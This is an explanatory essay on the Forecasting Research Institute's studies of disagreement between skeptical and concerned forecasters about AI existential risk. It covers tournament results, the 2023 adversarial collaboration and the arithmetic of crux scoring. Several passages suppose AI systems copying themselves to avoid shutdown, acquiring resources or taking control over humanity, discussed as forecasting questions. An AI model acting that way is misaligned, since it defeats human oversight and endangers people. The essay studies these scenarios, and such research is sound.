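# What drives the low AI catastrophe estimates of skeptical forecasters: the empirical studies

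## The gap between skeptical and concerned forecasters

Artificial intelligence is a possible existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. The worry is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, that those systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that humans will be unable to stop them. Some careful forecasters put the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100 at about one in a thousand, while others put it at one in five. Much of the empirical work on why they differ comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its researchers ask people for probabilities, have them argue with each other, and record what would change their estimates.

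### What a probability of extinction means

Humanity can go extinct only once, so a probability of extinction measures a forecaster's confidence rather than a frequency that can be checked. By contrast, if a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance regards it as about as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of a thousand. These estimates must still be consistent with each other (extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100), and a person's other forecasts can show whether their confidence is usually justified.

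In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes Tetlock's method for holding forecasters to account, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is of little use when the forecast is about human extinction. Harford also cites the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

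In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit very small probabilities well, because most of what they know about forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. In a discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed out that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that practiced forecasters are probably less suggestible, which is plausible but was a guess. The difference between 0.1% and 0.3% may therefore mean little, but the difference between 0.1% and 20% is harder to attribute to wording when both sides have answered the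 same question in the same format.

Many of the low estimates come from superforecasters, generalists whom Tetlock's earlier research identified as unusually accurate on questions such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost. Their skill persists from year to year, but nobody knows how far it carries over to forecasts about 2100, because the questions used to measure it mostly resolve within two years. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

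### The 2022 tournament

From June through October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to measure the disagreement. The 169 participants comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk. The experts included 32 AI specialists, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 people who study long-run dangers. In the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, Tetlock presented the tournament as a test of human judgment in domains that "some thoughtful skeptics have written off as inherently indeterminate".

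Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters or experts and revised their forecasts. The two groups argued with each other only in the later stages. Each team also wrote up the reasons for its members' forecasts.

Forecasters are usually paid for accuracy to encourage honest effort. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risks, because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Nor could anyone collect a payment for correctly predicting extinction. For questions about the years after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and they were scored on how accurately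 they predicted those answers. Prizes for good written rationales gave everyone a financial reason to be persuasive.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for events that AI causes:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
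|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is nearly forty for 2050 and two hundred for 2030. The smallest estimates are too uncertain to rely on much, but the pattern is consistent with a disagreement that is partly about timing.

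The groups differed over other dangers too. Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, against 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. In percentage points, the groups were much further apart on AI than on nuclear or biological risk, and closest on nuclear war. But nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and that ratio is not far from the one for AI. The gap in percentage points is wider for AI because the experts' estimate of that risk is much higher than the nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear war.

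The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high risk estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, and have little to do with AI. Forecasters with low estimates still cared about AI risk. When Hadshar and the institute's team asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce these risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

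*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of argument. The peer-reviewed version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result that could embarrass them is due for decades. It also notes that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. These findings are suggestive, but they don't show who is right, because people can also seek out confirming evidence for true beliefs.

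The reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, give the superforecasters only weak support. In both groups, the best scorers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, but that top fifth contained only five AI experts. And superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers.

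### Conditional forecasts and cruxes

Superforecasters' estimates may be low because they expect advanced AI to arrive late. Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another has happened, can help test this. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor) had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered gave a median 1% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with a superforecaster median of 0.225% for AI extinction without the assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

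Even when superforecasters assume that advanced AI arrives by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk is a sixth of the experts'. The assumption may also raise their estimate by less than it appears, because the later question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause, and the median superforecaster in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. When the question extended the deadline for extinction to 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, which are much closer in relative terms. How long advanced AI has to cause harm seems to matter at least as much as when it arrives.

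Researchers who want to know what drives an estimate can ask for many such conditional forecasts and look for the ones that move it. In what follows, the target question is the long-run question in dispute: will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate on the target question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of a skeptic who starts at 1% and thinks that some other event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate rises to 3.37%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average out to the starting point:

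0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The estimates a forecaster might hold after learning the answer to a question must average out, weighted by how likely each answer is, to the forecaster's current estimate, because anyone who expects to be more worried on average after hearing the answer should already be more worried. If a skeptic's estimate of AI catastrophe would stay at 1% either way, then even a question that sounds important is not a crux for that skeptic.

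### Objections to the tournament

Several readers and participants doubted that the two sides had fully considered each other's arguments. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, suspected that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that a couple of months' discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. He also wondered about the AI experts' backgrounds, since they might have been people who build robot arms. That seems too harsh, because the expert sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, as Rosenberg and colleagues note. But there were few of them, and the experts' medians on AI are based on about 30 people.

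Peter McCluskey, a participant who thought AI was underhyped, criticized the worried side's advocacy, including his own. He had spent so much time among people who shared his view that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people regarded recent AI advances as hype, and he arrived with no explanation ready for them. The superforecasters did not impress him much either. He later commented that Damien Laird, a fellow participant, "seemed more competent and diligent than most superforecasters".

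Engagement was low at times, and about 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details in the meantime. This participant had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another participant doubted that written comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls.

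Some of these complaints suggest that the superforecasters' estimates might be too low, and others that the experts' might be too high. The superforecasters may not have digested the case for AI risk, while the experts who volunteered, and then stayed, may have been unusually receptive to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, against 9% of the superforecasters. Some readers therefore suspected that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics. The short-run record does not settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

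The institute responded in 2023 with a smaller, more intensive study of 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues started with four possible explanations for the disagreement: the two sides might misunderstand each other, expect different things by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or disagree about something more basic than AI.

### A few shared beliefs or many separate doubts

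According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' write-ups, the superforecasters and experts who doubted the danger in 2022 argued that progress might stall, that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Some argued that AI systems would have no ill intent, others that people would not hand over critical systems to AI or that regulation would work.

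The low estimates could come from many largely unrelated doubts, or from one or two beliefs that support several of these arguments. For example, remote populations and human defenses are much more reassuring if AI remains roughly comparable to a human adversary than if it becomes vastly more capable. The arguments about intent and control seem stronger if AI remains a tool with no aims of its own.

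The difference matters because arguments that share a premise all fail if that premise is false. Suppose a skeptic thinks catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and gives each a one-in-four chance once the earlier ones have happened. The skeptic's estimate of catastrophe is then about 0.1%. If the doubts are separate and one turns out to be baseless, so that the step is certain, the estimate rises only to 0.4%.

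Now suppose that all five doubts depend on one belief, that AI will never far exceed human abilities. If that belief is wrong, each step becomes 80% likely, and the chance of catastrophe is about 33%. A skeptic who accepts this and still estimates 0.1% overall must be at least 99.7% sure of the belief. Evidence against it could then raise the estimate a hundredfold or more, whereas a skeptic with five separate doubts would have to lose most of them for the estimate to rise as much.

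## The 2023 adversarial collaboration and how far it moved anyone

From April 1 to May 31, 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024. The study was partly meant to test the complaint that people in the 2022 tournament had never properly taken in each other's arguments. If that explained the disagreement, two months of close argument with capable opponents should have narrowed it.

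### Who took part

The institute chose eleven skeptics from the 2022 tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and they had impressed the researchers or other participants with well-argued rationales and a cooperative manner. Despite their low estimates, some took the risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity as to a 25% chance.

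For the concerned group, the institute wanted eleven people likely to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, suggested the first names. The institute then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject well, such as people at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several had public records of accurate short-run forecasting, so the study did not simply compare forecasters with specialists.

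The sorting of participants into two groups was imperfect. On the study's own question, two skeptics started above 1% (at 3% and 1.5%), and two members of the concerned group started below 10% (at 9% and 4%). The most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were one percentage point apart.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, the most the institute would pay for, and the median member of the concerned group put in 31. Some of the difference comes from extra assignments. The researchers asked the skeptics to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how advanced AI could transform the world, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions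 with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and rationales.

Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

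Participants and researchers suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers quickly turned about eleven promising ones into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked everyone to spend around ten minutes on each. They turned the most promising ideas into four additional questions, worded more carefully, and participants spent about an hour on each and wrote a rationale. Three of the four had deadlines in 2030, and the fourth was about economic growth up to 2070. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened.

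### The target question

The question in dispute was "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" Any one of three outcomes would count as an existential catastrophe:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years, starting before 2100.
- World economic output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

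Matthews (2024), writing in *Vox*, summed this up as "extinction or, at best, hell on earth".

AI counts as the cause of the catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI made after 2022. Half the panel would work on global health and half on long-run risks. No panel could meet after an extinction, so its main purpose is to define what forecasters should imagine. All humans choosing to become digital beings would not count as a catastrophe.

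This definition covers many causes but few outcomes. It would include terrorists using advanced AI to design a virus that they could not otherwise have made and that killed everyone, but not an AI seizing control of the world and leaving a billion people alive with a working economy. In a comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. He thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, though his estimates were otherwise similar to the concerned group's.

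Greenblatt's objection is a good reason not to read a low answer as confidence that AI will turn out well, but it explains little of the gap between the two groups. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, the median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among skeptics.

### How the estimates changed

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
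|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. This modest convergence depends on one person in each group, since the median of eleven forecasts is the sixth-highest. The concerned group's median would have stayed at 25% if one participant had not gone from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' would have stayed at 0.10% if one participant had not gone from 0.1% to 0.12%. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% because the two who were most worried at the start became less worried.

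Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and nobody in that group raised theirs. They gave these reasons:

| Start | End | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on an AI takeover that does not quickly kill everyone |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public attention to AI risk, which made a slowdown or coordination more likely |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
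| 22.9% | 17.5% | Humans' record of wiping out related species looked less bleak than assumed |
| 21% | 18% | Useful regulation in the US and EU seemed likely, and the first estimate had left it out |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six cited those reactions. Together, these three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's members lowered their estimates. One of them, who went from 60% to 30%, accounts for 30 of those points and mentioned a public statement on AI risk by most of the field's leading figures. All three would probably have lowered their estimates because of the news in April and May, even without meeting a skeptic.

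The participant who went from 65% to 55% credited the forum discussions, but doesn't seem to have become much more hopeful. They now gave about 10% to a future in which AI takes over and humanity survives for a time, an outcome the target question does not count as a catastrophe.

Of the eleven skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one made no change. The eleventh had mistyped their first forecast and corrected it to one in a million, so the lowest starting estimate in the table is an error.

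The skeptic whose forecast rose most in percentage points went from 0.4% to 1.1%. This skeptic had begun to worry about a period in which AI systems were gaining control over humans but were not yet clearly superior, and thought the rivalry could turn dangerous. Another went from 0.05% to 0.07% after reflecting that 77 years is a long time. A third began at one in a hundred million and reasoned that there was about a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. This skeptic multiplied the estimate by ten to be consistent and then, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", by ten again.

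Some of the skeptics raised their estimates and then lowered them. One went up after discussing whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, then went down after concluding that regulation would slow the technology, and finished at 2%, down from 3%. Another went from 0.1% to 0.3% after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came a century later, then lowered the estimate to 0.2% after working out that an economy of under $1 trillion implied the deaths of at least 85% of humanity.

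One skeptic calculated the risk step by step and got an answer about a hundred times smaller than their earlier forecast of 0.2%, but lowered the forecast only to 0.1%. They explained that they had hedged their earlier forecasts upward, partly because they disliked saying 0%. At least some of these figures, then, were mostly an allowance for being wrong, added to a much smaller calculated risk.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars in such projects usually run new experiments together. The participants in 2023 had only each other's arguments and the news, and most of the evidence they agreed to look for would not be available until 2030.

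### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. The arguments each group gave for its own view mostly matched those its opponents gave for that view. Both groups knew, for instance, that skeptics think extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, and that the concerned group regards controlling advanced AI as an unsolved technical problem.

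The arguments each group made differed slightly from those the other group attributed to it. Skeptics argued that there was little reason to be confident AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 was too soon for AI that dangerous. The concerned group did not list either point among the skeptics' main arguments, although a few individuals mentioned both. These are also two subjects on which the groups' long-run expectations differ most. Skeptics did not list the concerned group's argument that survival would require many things to go right.

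Skeptics were also much more likely to name precaution as one of the best arguments for concern, meaning that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention even if it is improbable. Someone can accept that argument and still put the risk at 0.1%. To some extent, then, the skeptics were crediting their opponents with a case for taking action rather than a case for a higher probability of catastrophe, which was the subject of the dispute.

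Rosenberg and colleagues call these results "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. Skeptics could reproduce most of the case for AI risk after a median of 80 hours' work, so it is hard to maintain that they had simply never heard it. The test is weaker evidence on whether the concerned group had absorbed the skeptics' case, because that group spent less than half as long on the project and had no comparable reading list. A person can also list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and the researchers allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

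The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether the other group had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or worse. Some participants added that their opponents had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong.

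For example, two forum participants who both knew the subject well could not agree on what they were arguing about. A skeptic with the alias Eve posted an essay in which Andrei Plakhov, an AI specialist at the Russian technology company Yandex, argues that standard training methods would stop an AI from pursuing a goal without limit. Wesley, from the concerned group, replied that Plakhov was attacking a view that worried machine-learning researchers basically do not hold, and linked to a technical paper. Eve accused Wesley of "pattern-matching" and said that the paper did not address the argument.

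### What a study of 22 people can support

The researchers kept the study small so that people could engage deeply, and they chose participants because they disagreed. This selection partly explains why the two groups' estimates started 250-fold apart. On a slightly narrower question in the 2022 tournament, the probability of AI-caused extinction, the median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The 250-fold gap should therefore not be used to measure how far experts and superforecasters differ in general.

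Recruitment may also have made persuasion less likely. The institute chose the skeptics because they had given low estimates in an earlier tournament, which was long and full of arguments about AI. People whom those arguments had moved a long way would have been less likely to qualify. The skeptics then held firm for another two months, but this is weaker evidence about how persuadable forecasters are than the same result from randomly chosen superforecasters would be.

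Open Philanthropy's role in the study raises a different problem. It funded the study, suggested or approved the domain experts in the concerned group, recommended reading for the skeptics and supplied one of the visiting experts. This was partly a response to critics of the 2022 tournament, who had complained that nobody there could make the case for AI risk well. The institute wanted people who could present that case clearly, and Open Philanthropy's staff knew who they were. But a group with so many members from one professional circle may share assumptions that other worried researchers would reject. The study can show why this group disagreed with the skeptics, but it is a poor guide to what AI researchers as a whole believe.

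Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their data to see how much the results depended on which 22 people took part. They repeatedly drew eleven people at random from each group, allowing repeats, and checked whether the same cruxes still ranked highest. For the concerned group, the top few kept their ranks. The skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in only about three-quarters of the samples, and much of the order lower down was noise. Resampling can reveal this instability but can't correct for a biased choice of participants, because every sample of a group draws on the same eleven people. FRI has put the anonymized data and code online in its *adversarial collab* repository.

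Nobody in either group has a track record on questions 77 years out. Rosenberg and colleagues write of long-range forecasts of technological change that "there is no evidence that anyone can do this well". The closest thing to encouraging evidence is earlier work by Tetlock and others, which found that experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat a simple extrapolation of past rates on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. The participants were also modest about their forecasts, and one member of the concerned group described theirs as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate".

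Even less is known about how well people forecast their own changes of mind, and the search for cruxes depends on such forecasts. Most answers were at least consistent. The researchers discarded only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts for being contradictory or implying certainty. But on one question about deadly AI incidents, the median member of the concerned group, when given ten minutes to think, expected such incidents to make them more worried. When given an hour, the median member expected to become less worried. Members of the group also often predicted that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. After governments and the public began to pay attention to AI risk, three members lowered their estimates, one by half.

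## How the importance of a crux is calculated

To compare the candidate cruxes, the researchers turned each participant's forecasts on a question into a single number. This number depends on how far each answer would move the participant's estimate and how likely the participant thinks each answer is. An event that would greatly raise someone's estimate therefore ranks low if that person is almost sure it won't happen.

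### Value of information

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, P(U), at 20%. She puts the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030, P(C), at 35%. If that happens, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, P(U | C), will rise to 28%.

The calculation also needs Alice's estimate if the event does not happen. Her two possible later estimates must average out to her current one, so the other three numbers determine it:

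P(U | not C) = (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

The researchers filled in this number for the real participants in the same way. They asked participants how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened, but not how likely it would be if the event didn't happen.

The next step is to measure how far each answer would move Alice. The study uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on a way of scoring forecasts called the log score. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened, so confident mistakes are very costly. The divergence is the improvement in score that Alice would expect from using her new estimate instead of her old one, if the new one is right:

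new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

With base-10 logarithms, moving from 20% to 28% gives 0.00797, and moving from 20% to 15.7% gives 0.00267. The value of information is the average of the two, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each answer is:

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems propose cruxes, describes the same quantity as the expected fall in uncertainty about U. It uses base-2 logarithms, which would make Alice's figure 0.015. It also points out that other measures of a question's usefulness can rank questions differently, and that some ignore how likely the crux is to happen.

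A figure of 0.0045 means little without something to compare it to. The best possible question would settle whether the catastrophe happens, taking Alice to 100% with probability 20% and to 0% with probability 80%. Its value is

−0.20 × log(0.20) − 0.80 × log(0.80) ≈ 0.217

Alice's crux is worth 2.08% as much as a perfect oracle, and this figure is its percent of maximum. Even a question that sounds important can score low on this scale. Alice's would move her from 20% to either 28% or 15.7%, which would have ranked it near the top for the concerned group. For modest changes, the value rises roughly with the square of the change, so a crux that moved Alice twice as far would be worth about four times as much.

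The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because many forecasts were very low, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw divergence gives the second change almost nine times the weight of the first. The order reverses only when each divergence is divided by its maximum, which gives about 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second. Percent of maximum is therefore the better measure for comparing skeptics with the concerned group, although the raw value is useful for ranking questions for one person.

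### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a crux is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. It is positive for a convergent crux, which should narrow the disagreement, and negative for a divergent one, which should widen it. A question can be informative to both people without bringing them closer together, for example if the answer makes both more worried by similar amounts.

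Rosenberg and colleagues first measure how much the two people disagree now. They add two divergences: what the first person would gain in log score by adopting the second's estimate if the second is right, and what the second would gain by adopting the first's if the first is right. They then calculate the same sum twice more, once for the estimates the two would hold if the crux happened and once for those they would hold if it didn't. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the weighted average of the two later ones.

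The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so the researchers base the weights on the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product of the two odds. If one person gives a crux odds of 99 to 1 and the other 1 to 99, the result is even odds, or 50%. Averaging odds this way ensures that the combined probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 100%.

The study's main example is a pair of participants with the aliases Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (from the concerned group). The question is whether METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Blake gives this a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%.

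| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If the testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake's odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315 ÷ 0.685 ≈ 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. The expected disagreement once the answer is known is therefore

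0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 ≈ 0.466

The value of discrimination is 0.493 − 0.466, or about 0.026. A perfect question would remove all 0.493 of the disagreement, so this question's value is 5.35% of the maximum.

Rosenberg and colleagues then say that the gap between Blake and Yael would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. They get that number by taking 5.35% off 22.7, which applies a percentage from the log scale to a gap measured in points. The plain weighted average of the two later gaps is slightly larger:

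0.2217 × 30.28 + 0.7783 × 19.21 ≈ 21.66

The expected narrowing is about one percentage point by either method, so the slip does not affect the conclusion that most of the disagreement would remain.

The choice of weights matters more. Yael's possible estimates must average 22.9% when weighted by Yael's own probabilities, and Blake's estimate barely moves, so Yael should expect the gap to stay at about 22.7 points. Blake gives the testers a lower chance of finding these abilities, 15%, and therefore thinks Yael will probably become less worried. With Blake's probability, the expected gap is about 20.9 points. The 5.35% is a compromise between Blake, who should expect the disagreement to shrink by almost a tenth, and Yael, who should expect no narrowing. The question counts as convergent only if Blake's view of how the tests will turn out is given some weight.

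### The ceiling on skeptics' expected updates

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. If they gave a 20% chance, then even if their estimate fell to zero in every other case, their expected future estimate would be 0.20 × 1% = 0.2%. That is twice their current estimate, so they should already have raised it. More generally, nobody should give more than a one-in-*k* chance that their estimate will ever rise *k*-fold.

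The ceiling is much less restrictive for the concerned group. Someone at 25% can coherently expect a 50% chance of moving to 50%, as long as they would otherwise drop to zero. The value of a perfect question is about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, because the answer would probably confirm what they already believed, and 0.24 for someone at 25%, roughly seventy times as much.

Small expected updates are therefore partly a mathematical consequence of low starting forecasts, and a skeptic who expects to end up near 0.1% after almost any news is not necessarily closed-minded. Rosenberg and colleagues identified each participant's single most informative question, and the median score on these questions was 9.53% of the maximum for skeptics and 5.29% for the concerned group. Picking each person's highest score from more than thirty quick forecasts tends to inflate the results for both groups, but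 there is no sign here that skeptics were less willing to learn from events.

But most cruxes scored far below the maximum. A question with a 10% chance of raising a skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, and a 90% chance of lowering it to zero, would score about 29% of the maximum. The median skeptic's score for the question about METR's tests was 0.90% of the maximum. Skeptics could have expected to learn much more from this question without contradicting themselves. They expected to learn little because they thought a positive finding was very unlikely, or because some of them would not have changed their estimates much after one, or both.

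### Using the other group's probabilities

One way to separate these reasons is to keep a skeptic's conditional forecasts but replace their probability of the crux with the concerned group's. The result estimates how much the concerned group should expect skeptics to learn. For the question about METR's tests, the median skeptic gave a 1% chance of a positive finding, and the median member of the concerned group gave 25%. When Rosenberg and colleagues made the substitution, the question's median value to skeptics rose about 120-fold, from 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, and its rank among the 37 questions rose from eighth to second.

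If the concerned group is right about how likely these abilities are, skeptics will be more surprised than they expect. The researchers suggest that the two sides could bet with each other on differences like this. Giving the concerned group the skeptics' probabilities had a much smaller effect, reducing the question's value to that group from 0.0032 to 0.0018.

Substituting the concerned group's probabilities cannot make a question valuable to skeptics who consider it irrelevant. With those probabilities, the median value to skeptics was still zero for 17 of the 37 questions. On those questions, the typical skeptic and the concerned group must either disagree about what the event means or both regard it as uninformative.

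The 120-fold rise is larger than the 25-fold difference between the groups' median probabilities because the medians come from different people. An imaginary skeptic who held all of the group's median forecasts would start with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, give a positive finding a 1% chance, and rise to 1% if it happened. The question's value for that person would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵, some eighty times the median of the skeptics' actual values. The same problem arises in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a companion study that used interviews with experts to produce 75 forecasting questions about AI risk. The study warns that a group's average updates can "tell a quite different story" from the average value of a question to its members.

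Changing one probability and leaving the rest alone is also somewhat artificial. If the imaginary skeptic accepted that a positive finding had a 25% chance and kept both conditional forecasts, their estimate of catastrophe should rise from 0.1% to about 0.32% at once, without waiting until 2030 for the result. The swapped calculation still measures how far the result would move them from the old 0.1%, so it is useful for finding disagreements about the crux but a poor prediction of how a persuaded skeptic would behave.

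### Weaknesses of conditional forecasts

These calculations all depend on people giving sensible answers to difficult questions, in most cases after about ten minutes' thought. Some answers contradict each other. For example, if a skeptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives some event a 25% chance and says that it would raise the estimate to 1%, the probability of catastrophe without the event would have to be −0.2%. The researchers could discard forecasts like these, but careless forecasts that are mathematically possible are harder to spot.

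When the crux is likely, calculating the missing answer magnifies small errors in the answer given. Suppose someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening. If they say the event would leave their estimate at 20%, the implied estimate without it is also 20%. If they say 21%, the implied estimate falls to 16%. They may have meant only that the event would raise the risk slightly, and may not have realized that their answer also implied a four-point drop if the event doesn't happen.

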